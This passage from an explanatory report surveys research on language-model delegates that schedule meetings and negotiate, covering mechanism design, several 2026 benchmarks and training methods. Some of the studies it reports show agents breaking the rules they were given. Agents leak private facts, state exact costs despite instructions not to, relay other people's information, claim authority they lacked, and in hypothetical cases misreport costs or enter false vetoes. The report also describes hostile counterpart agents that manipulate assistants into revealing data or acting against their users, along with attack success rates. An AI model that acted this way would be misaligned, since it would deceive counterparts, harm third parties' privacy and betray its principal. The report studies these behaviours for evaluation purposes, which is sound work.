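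If the delegates simply added VCG payments to DPOP, Ben's delegate would help to calculate his own payment and could tamper with it. The basic version of M-DPOP prevents this in four steps:

1. All the delegates run DPOP and find the best day.
2. For each delegate in turn, the others run DPOP again without it and ignore any messages it sends.
3. Each of the others calculates how much better off its principal would have been without the excluded person, and reports this number to a bank.
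4. The bank adds up the numbers and charges the excluded person.

Without Ana's delegate, the best day is Thursday. Ben's cost would have been 0 instead of 4, so his delegate reports 4. Chloe's would have been 2 instead of 1, so hers reports −1. The bank charges Ana 4 − 1 = 3, the same payment as before. The bank doesn't need access to anyone's calendar, but it learns how much Ana's preferences burdened Ben.

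Petcu and colleagues call an algorithm *faithful* if no agent can gain by departing from any part of it, whether by misreporting, miscalculating or altering messages. They prove that M-DPOP is faithful whatever the agents' private preferences are, provided all the other agents follow the algorithm. With a trusted centre, honesty is an agent's best strategy regardless of what the others do. The researchers describe M-DPOP's weaker guarantee as a consequence of decentralization.

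The proof also assumes that agents are self-interested but helpful, meaning that they follow the rules unless breaking them would make them strictly better off. Ben's delegate could make Ana pay more by reporting 10 to the bank instead of 4, but the assumption rules this out because Ben would gain nothing. In real life, Ben might do it out of spite or as a threat. The proof further assumes that the outcome is disastrous if the agents fail to settle on the same value, which keeps an unhappy delegate from ignoring the result.

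Running DPOP once with everybody and once more without each participant would take a lot of computation in a large organisation, so the full version of M-DPOP reuses messages that the excluded agent could not have influenced. When the friends' delegates leave Ana out, Ben's delegate can keep the row it already received from Chloe's. In tests on meeting scheduling, Petcu and colleagues avoided up to 87% of the extra computation this way. In problems where nearly everything was connected, they could reuse only about 20%.

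### Combining honesty with privacy

M-DPOP's guarantee ignores the harm that honest messages can do to privacy. Farhadi and Jennings include this harm in what each agent tries to achieve. In their mechanism, DSM, an agent's benefit from a negotiation is

*V* − *βZ* − Σ *θⱼLⱼ*

where *V* is the value of the agreement, *Z* the number of rounds and *β* the agent's cost per round. *Lⱼ* is the privacy it loses to counterpart *j*, and *θⱼ* is how much it minds that loss. The agent can treat each counterpart differently. Ana might want her boss to believe that she is always available, for example, while wanting her colleagues to know when she is not. *Lⱼ* measures how far the messages move a counterpart's beliefs away from what she would like that counterpart to think.

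DSM combines the calculation of how many slots to offer, described earlier, with a system of scores and points that gives the agents a reason to answer honestly. With three levels, an invitee scores each offered slot 0 if it is impossible, 1 if it is possible but unsatisfactory, or 2 if it is fully satisfactory. The invitee loses a point from its account for each 1 it gives, but none for a 0 or 2. If the initiator finds an acceptable slot, it collects these points and gives a reward to any invitee that scored the chosen slot 1.

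Suppose Ana's delegate offers Tuesday and Wednesday, and the others expect each day to have a one-half chance of winning. Ben's delegate scores them 1 and 2, Chloe's scores them 2 and 1, and each spends one point. The reward has to be 2 so that an invitee gets back one point on average.

| | Points spent | Reward if Tuesday wins | Reward if Wednesday wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | 2 |

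Ana's delegate receives 2 points and gives away 2 whichever day it picks, so it picks Tuesday, which is better for Ana. If both days suited Chloe equally well, her delegate would score both days 2 and give away no points. Ana's delegate would then lose a point by choosing Tuesday and gain one by choosing Wednesday, so it would have to consider how much Ben minds Tuesday.

Since invitees neither gain nor lose points on average, their scores should depend only on which day they want. But Ben wants Wednesday, and his delegate can give Tuesday a 0 without using any points. Farhadi and Jennings prevent such false vetoes by assuming that failing to agree has an infinite cost, which makes any added risk of failure unacceptable. This argument doesn't hold for the friends, whose cost of failure is only 6. If a false veto makes the meeting fail with probability *q*, Ben's average cost, leaving points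 aside, is 1 + 5*q*, which is less than his cost of 4 on Tuesday if *q* is below 60%. Farhadi and Jennings leave finite costs to future work, and CalBench, which uses DSM as one of its reference protocols, assumes truthful agents.

Protecting privacy can also make the outcome less fair. An initiator that gives high weight to keeping its calendar private offers one slot at a time, starting with the one it ranks highest, so it gets its best feasible slot. Requiring several offers per round gives the others more influence but reveals more. In Farhadi and Jennings's simulations, raising the minimum from 1 offer to 25 increased the highest average privacy loss by 57%.

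The simulations had 5 to 10 agents and 100 possible outcomes per negotiation. When speed and privacy were equally important, DSM gave the agents up to 67.5% more benefit than the existing distributed methods it was compared with. The advantage fell to 23.4% when privacy mattered more. All the simulated agents followed the rules, so these results measure only the quality of the agreements. The case for honesty depends on the proofs.

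### How language models report

A language model may misreport its preferences even under a strategy-proof rule, where no participant can gain by lying. People often do so because they misunderstand or distrust the rule. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested language models on *matching*, in which a rule pairs participants according to their rankings, as in school admissions. Matching can avoid the impossibility theorem without payments because each participant is assumed to care only about their own place, whereas everyone in a meeting gets the same day.

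Hoshino and colleagues used three rules:

- Under *deferred acceptance* (DA), applicants apply to their first choice, which provisionally keeps the best ones. The rest apply to their next choice, and this continues until nobody has to move. Applicants cannot gain by misreporting.
- *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* (EADA) changes the result to give applicants better places, but is not strategy-proof.
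- Under *top trading cycles* (TTC), participants exchange their claims to places in closed loops. This rule is strategy-proof.

The language models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects had in comparable tests of DA and EADA. Agents can gain by lying only under EADA, yet TTC did not always produce more honest reports than EADA, so the models were not simply working out when a lie would help them. They may tend to answer truthfully in general, or the wording of the task may have influenced them. Formal rules also generally led to more stable and efficient matches than free negotiation between the agents.

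*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested VCG in single-item auctions. The highest of three bidders wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always best. The researchers ran 30 auctions with each of two models and checked whether the winner had bid its true value of 90.

| Model | Highest-value bidder won | Winner bid its true value | Range of winning bids |
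|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75–100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 90 |

Llama 3.1's winning bids averaged only 0.93 below the true value, so they look more like imprecision than a strategy. They also did little harm. In Albayaydh and Zhao's example, the other bidders value the item at 40 and 65, so any bid above 65 wins at the same price. But overbidding at 100 against a rival who bid 95 would have meant paying 95 for an item worth 90, and underbidding at 75 against a rival who bid 80 would have meant losing the item and a gain of 10. Someone who checked only whether the right bidder won would have seen no difference between the two models.

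Both models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, and a single auction is much simpler than a series of meetings. The bidders in this test also had no principal who asked them to lie. A delegate that reports honestly by default might still enter a false veto if Ben told it to "get me out of Tuesday". Whether it should do so is a separate question from whether the lie would benefit Ben.

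## How well language-model delegates coordinate

Unlike a conventional scheduling program, which follows its protocol exactly, a language model has to decide what to ask, keep track of the answers and enter the day it agreed to. It can fail at any of these while its messages still read well. Several research groups tested language-model agents in 2026. Some scored whether the agents reached a workable agreement, and others scored how good the agreement was for the group or for one principal. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on another.

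### Placing the meeting

CalBench's main test has 90 tasks. In each, five agents with 16-slot calendars must schedule five meetings, one after another, with three of the agents in each meeting. Errands already fill most of every calendar, and some are fixed. Every errand has a cost of 1 in half of the tasks, and costs range from 1 to 3 in the other half.

Zou and colleagues tested seven models, all well behind the best of late 2026, in mixed teams. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini played in every game, while Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro took turns in the fifth seat. (An appendix describes teams of identical models, but the reported numbers of seats fit only mixed ones.)

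The language models scheduled 77% to 93% of their meetings, depending on the model and the type of costs. IMAP, the protocol in which everyone sends a full cost list to one agent, scheduled all of them. The comparison favours IMAP, because the language models were told not to share their cost functions and could describe a slot only in words such as "difficult".

A meeting counts only if all three participants enter the same slot. If three fairly careful agents each make a mistake 7% of the time, independently of one another, only about 80% of meetings succeed (0.93³ ≈ 0.80). A model's score therefore also depends on its teammates.

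*MASBench* includes a simpler scheduling problem without costs. Five agents with private calendars use a group chat to find a 20-minute window when all of them are free, and each of the 200 tasks has two to five such windows. The researchers first let the agents talk freely, then gave them structured notes of everyone's availability and of the times already proposed or rejected, and finally added a protocol with a broad search, a round of proposals and a vote. The table shows how often the agents found a window that worked.

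| Model | Free chat | With notes | With notes and protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 40% | 63.5% |

The protocol helped every model, and for Gemini it also cut message length by about half compared with notes alone. All four models are small or old, and newer ones would probably do better in free chat. But an ordinary program would solve all 200 tasks by offering each window in turn and collecting yes-or-no answers.

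### Agreements that only sound right

Agents can also finish a pleasant conversation with a plan that doesn't work. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with HICO-Bench, a set of 180 everyday scenarios such as splitting a bill, booking shared equipment or arranging a meeting. In one, Maya is due to give a client pitch tomorrow and asks her colleague Leo for help, but only she knows whether she can attend.

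Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, chosen so that no plan is right in both. For example, Leo should review Maya's slides if she can attend, but present in her place if she can't. An agent that always offers to take over fails one version, even if the offer sounds supportive.

Kang and colleagues count a run as a success only if it passes two checks. After the conversation, each agent separately records the plan in a fixed format, and a program checks that the two records match and that the plan satisfies both people's private conditions. A language model then checks that the conversation supports the plan. A run fails this second check, for example, if an agent approved extra work by claiming authority it did not have.

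Thirteen models were tested in 240 runs each, always with the small model Qwen3-8B as the partner. The table shows seven of them. The last column is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the agent achieved its goal.

| Model | Plan works | Conversation supports it | Both | Goal rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 26% | 20% | 7.47 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 63% | 51% | 9.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74% | 57% | 52% | 9.61 |
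| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 66% | 59% | 9.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 83% | 76% | 9.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 86% | 81% | 9.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 87% | 83% | 9.54 |

Across all thirteen models, 36% of conversations with a goal rating of 8 or more failed at least one check. GPT-5.6 Luna received higher goal ratings than Gemini 3.7 Flash, which succeeded far more often. A principal who skims a transcript to see whether the delegate succeeded could easily make the same mistake as the rater.

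The top two models differ by four runs out of 240, too few to rank them, and both companies have since released stronger models. Some of the failures may be due to the partner model, Qwen3-8B, which also has to record the plan correctly.

The second check is strict. In one run, Qwen3-8B told its partner that two people's times for using a shared table overlapped, when they were four minutes apart. The partner accepted this, and the run failed even though both agents recorded a correct plan that the two people could have followed. The language model's verdicts in this check are also less certain than the program's. In a small comparison, two human experts agreed with the program in every case and with the language model in 82% of cases.

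### What the schedule costs and who bears it

CalBench also measures how good a workable schedule is. Zou and colleagues compare each agent's cost with its cost in the optimal schedule for the same meetings. The *excess cost* is how much higher the actual cost is, or zero if it is lower. They measure unfairness by how far each agent's gain or loss is from the team's average.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe meet on Wednesday although Tuesday is the optimal schedule.

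| | Cost on Tuesday | Cost on Wednesday | Change | Excess cost | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | +3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 3.67 |
| Chloe | 1 | 3 | +2 | 2 | 1.33 |

The average change is +0.67, and each person's unfairness score is how far their own change is from that average. If the friends had met on Tuesday, everyone would have scored zero on both measures, even though Ben would have borne more than half of the total burden. Unfairness is defined relative to the optimal schedule, so that schedule's division of burdens counts as fair.

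The next table gives the results for the tasks with varied costs. DSM is the protocol in which invitees score the slots they are offered. Zou and colleagues ran it once with broad offers and once with at most two slots per offer and a high penalty for revealing slots.

| | Meetings placed | Excess cost | Unfairness | Messages per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 3.50 |
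| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 3.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 3.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 3.56 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 3.76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.20 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 3.44 |
| IMAP | 100% | 0.32 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| DSM, broad offers | 99% | 0.46 | 0.82 | 2.78 |
| DSM, narrow offers | 49% | 2.08 | 1.87 | 4.43 |

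Llama's excess cost is lower than IMAP's, but Llama failed to place almost a quarter of its meetings. Unplaced meetings displace no errands, so the lower excess cost does not make Llama the better scheduler. IMAP placed every meeting and still had some excess cost because it schedules one meeting at a time.

Sending more messages did not reliably lower the cost. Llama sent the fewest messages and had the lowest excess cost. But GPT-5.4 Mini sent fewer than Claude and had more than three times Claude's excess cost. In the tasks with equal costs, Qwen sent the fewest messages and had more than twice the excess cost of DeepSeek.

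The content of the messages may explain more. GPT-5.4 Mini proposed slots about as often as the other models and mentioned its availability slightly more often. But it mentioned its own costs or constraints only 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the others. If Ben's delegate writes only that he can make Tuesday or Wednesday, the other delegates can't tell that Tuesday is much worse for him. The instructions allowed the agents to describe a slot as difficult, so GPT-5.4 Mini could have said more.

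GPT-5.4 Mini's silence is a plausible cause of its unfair results, but the test doesn't prove it. In the 504 games between identical models, agents moved one of the most expensive errands 311 times, and GPT-5.4 Mini accounted for 102 of these, more than any other model. It may instead have given too little weight to its own costs. Llama had the lowest privacy loss in the varied-cost tasks and the fairest results, so protecting privacy does not have to make the burdens less equal.

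Agents placed all their meetings in 358 of 630 cases, counting each agent in each game as one case. In 26% of those 358 cases, the agent's cost was still above the optimum. This share ranged from 12% for Claude to 42% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

### Why the privacy scores don't compare

Zou and colleagues report a VPS privacy loss of 3.49 for Llama and 12.40 for IMAP. They calculated the two numbers in different ways, so the lower figure for Llama is not evidence that a conversation reveals less than a cost list.

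For IMAP, a program applies fixed rules to each message. If Ben's cost list has a number for slot 3, the program always counts it as certain that he can make that slot. Conversations have no such fixed meanings, so after each round the researchers asked every agent how its beliefs about each slot in the other agents' calendars had changed, on a scale from −3 to 3. Only changes towards the truth count, and the largest change counts as 1. The result depends on how well the agents notice and report what they have learned.

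To check these reports, Zou and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read the messages from 90 of the mixed-team games and estimate what each recipient could have learned. Its estimate was 2.6 times as high as the agents' own. When Gemini and an agent both recorded a change of belief about the same slot, they agreed on its direction only 64% of the time. The researchers therefore treat the agents' reports as a lower bound.

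The scores are more useful for comparisons within the same method. For example, the first agent to speak about a meeting lost more privacy on average than those who spoke later (4.71 against 3.78), although its costs were not noticeably different. A group that meets often could take turns speaking first.

### Getting a good outcome for the principal

CalBench judges the agents mainly as a team. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, instead scores an agent on how well it represents one principal. In the calendar tasks, another agent requests a meeting at a time when the principal is busy. At least three other slots are free for both people, and the agent knows how much its principal values each one. The other person's preferences are the reverse. In the marketplace tasks, the agent has to buy a product from a seller whose first price is above the buyer's limit.

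*Outcome optimality* is the share of the available value that the agent secures:

(*v* − *v*min) / (*v*max − *v*min)

Here *v* is the value of the agreed outcome to the principal, and *v*min and *v*max are the lowest and highest values among the outcomes both sides could accept. If Ana values three free slots at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, a meeting in the second slot scores (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.33. If a seller would accept as little as 40 euros and a buyer would pay up to 60, a price of 57 scores 3/20 = 0.15 for the buyer.

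*Due diligence* measures the agent's process, as the share of decisions in which it acted like a simple reference program. That program gathers the relevant information first, opens with the principal's best option and concedes only after trying better options. An agent that accepts the first offer without looking at the calendar might get a good slot by luck, but its due diligence score would be low.

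Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each with Gemini 3 Flash as the counterparty. All four models now have newer successors. Nearly every run ended in an agreement, but average outcome optimality was below 0.5 in the calendar tasks and close to zero in the marketplace, where the sellers captured almost all the value. Agents in an earlier Microsoft marketplace simulation were just as compliant, accepting the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time.

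Telling the agents to consult every available source and push for the best possible result helped some models. It raised GPT-5.4's outcome optimality by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the marketplace, but made hardly any difference to GPT-4.1.

Microsoft calls a run "robust" if outcome optimality and due diligence are both at least 0.5. Every model was robust in more than half of its calendar runs, including 63% for GPT-4.1 and 90% for Gemini 3 Flash. This is puzzling because the average outcome optimality in calendar runs was below 0.5.

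The two results are easy to reconcile for GPT-4.1. If 63% of its runs scored 0.6 and the rest scored 0.2, the average would be 0.45. They are harder to reconcile for Gemini. With 90% of its runs at 0.5 or higher, its average must be at least 0.45, and it can stay below 0.5 only if those robust runs average less than 0.56. Nearly all of them would have to score at or just above 0.5. This is possible because the middle of three evenly spaced slots scores exactly 0.5. The two results may also come from different instructions, since Microsoft does not specify which ones each result used. In either case, a careful agent can count as "robust" after securing only half of what was available.

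A later test gives more reason to doubt the lowest scores. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted both types of task and scored them with the same formula.

| Model | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

GPT-4.1 scored close to zero in the original marketplace, where Microsoft classed 95% of its runs as negligent, meaning that both process and outcome were poor. In the adapted version, it captured four-fifths of the value. The opponents and the interface were different, but it is unclear which change mattered. A near-zero score is therefore weak evidence that a model bargains badly in general.

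Outcome optimality also does not account for the other people. The three friends can all meet only on Tuesday or Wednesday. Tuesday is better for the group but worse for Ben, so his delegate scores 0 if it accepts Tuesday. An agent that misreported Ben's costs to get Wednesday would score 1. Microsoft acknowledges the related limit that pushing hard for a better slot can damage the principal's relationship with the other person.

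### Hostile counterparts

Microsoft also replaced the ordinary counterparts with hostile ones, which try to extract private information, steer the agent towards a worse outcome, or pressure it into skipping its checks. According to *Generating data*, part of the test's documentation, these counterparts follow either hand-written attacks or "whimsical" strategies that a language model derives from Wikipedia articles.

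Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 regularly refused such requests in the calendar tasks. The other three models usually kept negotiating and got substantially worse outcomes. The agents refused more often in the marketplace. When they negotiated, they did about as poorly as they had with ordinary sellers, from whom they gained almost nothing. Microsoft suggests that hostile intent is harder to detect when a request looks like an ordinary social one.

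Refusing a meeting can also hurt the principal, who may need it even if the other agent behaves badly. Ana's delegate could refuse a demand to see her whole calendar and still offer Tuesday. A useful test would distinguish delegates that refuse only the demand from those that refuse to meet at all.

Microsoft's software lets developers test defences one at a time. The options in *Running benchmarks* include separate instructions to protect private information, verify facts before acting, keep pushing for the user and maximise the user's outcome. Separate tests are useful because a defence can improve one score while lowering another. For example, an agent that reveals nothing may protect its user's privacy but fail to explain why a proposed time is bad.

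### Training better delegates

Companies train general assistants to be open and agreeable, which can be a disadvantage in a negotiation. Hua and colleagues therefore trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to bargain, using a method they call SocialRL. The model played six games, which included the calendar and marketplace tasks as well as games about dividing up items, haggling over second-hand goods and negotiating a job contract. Its only reward came at the end of each conversation and depended on what it had obtained for its principal. In the calendar and marketplace tasks, it earned nothing without an agreement.

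Training on a single game raised the model's score from 0.30 to 0.54 in the calendar task and from 0.17 to 0.84 in the marketplace. As a buyer, the trained model opened below its target price 78% of the time, compared with 3% before training.

Skills learned in one game did not always carry over to others. Training only on calendars reduced the model's score for job contracts from 0.48 to 0.31 and for second-hand goods from 0.32 to 0.17. The researchers used such measurements to choose an order for training on all six games, starting with calendars so that later stages could reverse these losses. The resulting model averaged 0.627, about the same as GPT-4.1, and scored 0.74 on the calendar task, higher than GPT-5.5. Training in a random order gave a calendar score of only 0.54.

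This reward has the same limitation as outcome optimality. In the calendar task, the two people have opposite preferences, so a higher score for one principal means a worse meeting time for the other. SocialRL can teach a delegate to stop giving in too easily, but the calendar score does not measure whether the delegate also finds better agreements for everyone.

Kang and colleagues reward a model for reaching a plan that works for both people. The difficulty is that the result arrives only at the end, when it is hard to tell which message made the difference. Their method, Paired-Credit Policy Optimization (PaCPO), uses the two versions of each scenario to find out:

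1. After each of the model's turns, the trainer asks it separately what plan it would record if the conversation ended there.
2. A program checks that plan against both versions of the scenario.
3. Once the private fact is available to the model in both conversations, a plan earns credit if it fits its own version and the plan from the other version does not.
4. The method moves part of the final reward to the turns at which this credit appears, without changing the total.

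Before Maya reveals whether she can attend, Leo's plan is the same in both versions and can be right in only one. The training rewards him for asking her and then changing his plan to suit her answer.

Training Qwen3-8B with PaCPO increased its success on HICO-Bench from 20.4% to 28.3% (from 49 to 68 of 240 runs). Two standard training methods, PPO and GRPO, reached 60 and 63 runs with the same number of practice conversations, so PaCPO beat the better one by only five runs. Scheduling remained difficult for the PaCPO-trained model, which arranged a joint meeting in 15% of runs, up from 10%, and scheduled shared equipment in 7.5%, up from 2.5%. Choosing a more capable model still improves success much more than this training does.

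### When one side has the stronger agent

If delegates differ this much in skill, their principals may get unequal deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each employee had a $100 budget. The agents then advertised, haggled and made deals in a Slack channel without consulting anyone.

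Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees learned which market was real only after completing a survey. The real market was one with only Opus agents, which had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

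In the mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. Anthropic estimated that, for the same item across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are noticeable because the average price was about $20 and the median was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

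The participants largely failed to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. People who judge a single sale can't see what a better agent would have obtained, so someone who received $38 for a broken bike may be quite satisfied.

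Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who gave their agents this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the instruction did not get sellers or buyers significantly better prices.

More reasoning does not necessarily win an agent a larger share of the gains either. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, compared GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort in 720 negotiations. Negotiations averaged 2.53 rounds at the highest level and 2.95 at the lowest, so less was lost to delay, but the division of the gains between the two sides did not change.

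Project Deal covered one week among colleagues who had volunteered, with mostly inexpensive goods and two models from the same company. The weaker agents made deals only in markets where no goods changed hands. The trial is still better evidence about unequal agents than a simulation with invented preferences, because the participants owned the goods and had told the agents in interviews what they wanted. Those interviews lasted less than ten minutes and left out information that bargaining skill could not replace. For example, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

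## Leaks and manipulation between language-model agents

Ben's delegate can rule out Monday by entering a veto, or it can write that Ben looks after his father on Mondays. Both messages block the same day, but the second also reveals something about Ben and his father, who has no part in the meeting. A language model can reveal a diagnosis, a budget or a friend's plans in the same way, often to make a refusal sound polite. Older protocols can't reveal such details because their messages have no place to give a reason. Zou and colleagues note that typed messages can give away slots and costs, but never contain the private descriptions in a calendar.

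### When sharing breaks privacy

Ben's colleagues already know about his father, so he would probably not mind if his delegate mentioned it to them, but he might mind if it told a client. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of *contextual integrity* explains the difference. In this theory, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. The norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what terms the recipient gets it. For example, a patient's test results can properly go to a doctor but not to an employer.

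A delegate therefore can't simply sort facts into secret and public ones. Hylak gives the example of a roommate's agent asking whether Hylak has recently bought dish soap. His agent needs his list of past orders to answer. The same list would answer a question about the most embarrassing thing he has bought, which is none of the roommate's business.

### Seven kinds of conversation

AgentSocialBench, a test by Wang and Jiang (2026), applies contextual integrity to personal agents. In its 352 invented scenarios, users have private facts about their health, money, work and other parts of life. A fact counts as leaked if an agent states it or gives a hint from which someone could infer it. The table shows the range of results across the models tested when they had no added privacy instructions.

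| Interaction | Scenarios | Example | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's own agents, across domains | 100 | Planning a hike without mentioning cancer treatment | 0.40–0.67 |
| An agent and another human | 100 | Planning a birthday dinner without revealing money problems | 0.21–0.30 |
| Two users' agents | 50 | Arranging joint workouts without revealing a heart condition | 0.14–0.29 |
| Group chat | 28 | Planning a party without revealing a job loss | 0.16–0.30 |
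| A coordinator and several people | 23 | Collecting salary expectations from job candidates | 0.06–0.20 |
| Competition | 23 | Competing for a job without revealing current pay | 0.08–0.10 |
| People of different closeness | 28 | Telling a sister about diabetes but not an acquaintance | Near 0 |

The third row is closest to the situation of Ana's and Ben's delegates. At these rates, an agent that knows ten private facts relevant to the conversation would reveal or hint at one to three of them.

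The rates in the first row are much higher but harder to interpret. If the agent that handles Sarah's health tells the agent that handles her social life about her chemotherapy, she may not object, since both agents serve her. The danger is that the second agent could then tell her hiking group.

The prompts may explain much of the low rates at the bottom of the table. Wang and Jiang describe this condition as having no privacy guidance, and its wording encourages agents to share whatever is useful and to be detailed. But coordinators were also told never to pass one participant's information to another, competitors were warned that rivals might try to extract secrets, and agents in the last row were told to follow the strictest applicable rule when writing to a group. The results therefore don't show that competition or differences in closeness alone make agents discreet.

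Wang and Jiang conclude that more capable models leak more, but their results only partly support this. Kimi K2.5 completed 93% of its tasks and had the highest leakage in the first three rows of their table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 94% and leaked less. Between one user's agents, its leakage was 0.50 and Kimi's was 0.67. Between two users' agents, its leakage was 0.19 and Kimi's was 0.29.

### How paraphrasing can increase leaks

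Wang and Jiang tried to reduce leaks by teaching agents to replace a secret with something vaguer, such as "has some health considerations" instead of a specific diagnosis. They tested this at two levels of detail, and it helped less than expected.

| Instructions | Leakage, two parties | Leakage, three or more |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Privacy rules and suggested paraphrases | 0.33 | 0.13 |
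| The same, with templates, sensitivity limits and a checklist | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The small improvement with two parties came from conversations among one user's own agents, while leakage rose when an agent talked with another human or another user's agent. Wang and Jiang call this the *abstraction paradox*. An agent that would have said nothing about its user's diet now has an approved way to mention it, and writes that the user "has some health considerations that affect meal choices".

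Under the fullest instructions, agents hinted at or omitted 77–93% of the facts they had previously stated outright, but they also hinted at 10–20% of the facts they had previously kept to themselves.

The total therefore rises or falls depending on how much the agents leaked before the instructions. Suppose agents state 20 of 100 facts openly and stay silent about the other 80. The instructions turn 15% of the silent cases (12) into hints. They also turn 40% of the open statements (8) into hints and another 40% (8) into silence. The total rises from 20 leaks to 24, but only 4 of these are open statements. If the agents had stated 60 facts at the start, the same percentages would reduce the total from 60 to 42.

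The paradox also depends on counting a hint as a full leak. Most people would rather have a friend hear about "health considerations" than about cancer, so the new leaks are probably less harmful than the old ones. The scoring is also strict. In the hiking example, "health considerations that limit activity intensity" is an acceptable paraphrase but "medical reasons for needing lighter activity" is a partial leak, even though the two phrases reveal almost the same thing.

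When scheduling, Ben's delegate can say that he is unavailable on Mondays without paraphrasing the reason as "a family commitment." A paraphrase is useful only if the other side needs part of the information, such as when a restaurant needs to know about an allergy.

Paraphrases also don't prevent people from combining clues. In Wang and Jiang's example, an agent asks for flat routes under a kilometre, rest stops every 200 metres and no exposure to cold. It names no illness, but the list strongly suggests one. Such indirect disclosures remained common even with the fullest instructions.

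### Why CalBench found no such leaks

In CalBench's main test, Zou and colleagues found no leaked event descriptions, even though the agents' calendars included sensitive entries such as an intake session at an eating disorder clinic.

The most important difference is probably that CalBench's agents did not need the reasons behind their constraints. Each entry came with a cost, so an agent could negotiate by saying "slot 4 is difficult for me" without considering the clinic. In AgentSocialBench, the secret affects which plan will work. Sarah's hike has to be short and shaded because of her treatment, so her agent must explain those limits without revealing the treatment.

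The prompts also differed. CalBench's agents were told not to share the details of errands or meetings with people outside them, while AgentSocialBench's basic prompt encouraged sharing. CalBench checked for revealed descriptions, whereas AgentSocialBench also counts hints, so a remark about "a health matter" might count as a leak only in AgentSocialBench.

Zou and colleagues found leaks in the games between identical models, where some agents probed for private information. About one in a thousand messages revealed a personal event (35 of 36,858). Agents leaked numbers more often, stating exact costs in 797 messages although the prompt forbade it. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 712 of those messages.

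Agents also passed on what others had told them. Gemini 3 Flash told a third agent about someone else's costs or errands 678 times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 516 times. For example, Ana's delegate might tell Chloe's how inconvenient Tuesday is for Ben. The only instruction Ben can give his own delegate to prevent this is to reveal less to Ana's.

### Counterparts that seek private information

Most of the leaks described so far happened without anyone trying to cause them. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tests what happens when the other party's agent tries to cause one. An assistant plans a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package with a service provider's agent. The provider's agent helps with the task but also pursues a hidden aim, giving reasons that sound relevant to the task. It gives up after a few turns if the assistant resists.

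The test has 12 invented users and 864 attacks. Of the attacks, 611 are attempts to get private information. The other 253, which the researchers call security attacks, are meant to make the assistant act against its user's wishes. Most of these are attempts to sell the user unnecessary or unsuitable services, and the rest are attempts to get plans cancelled or harmful emails sent. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded across all three domains.

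| Model | Privacy attacks | Security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 24% |

Resisting manipulation and keeping secrets are evidently separate skills, since Claude was the best of the three at one and did poorly at the other. (A later Claude model also refused most often when it faced SocialReasoning-Bench's hostile counterparts.)

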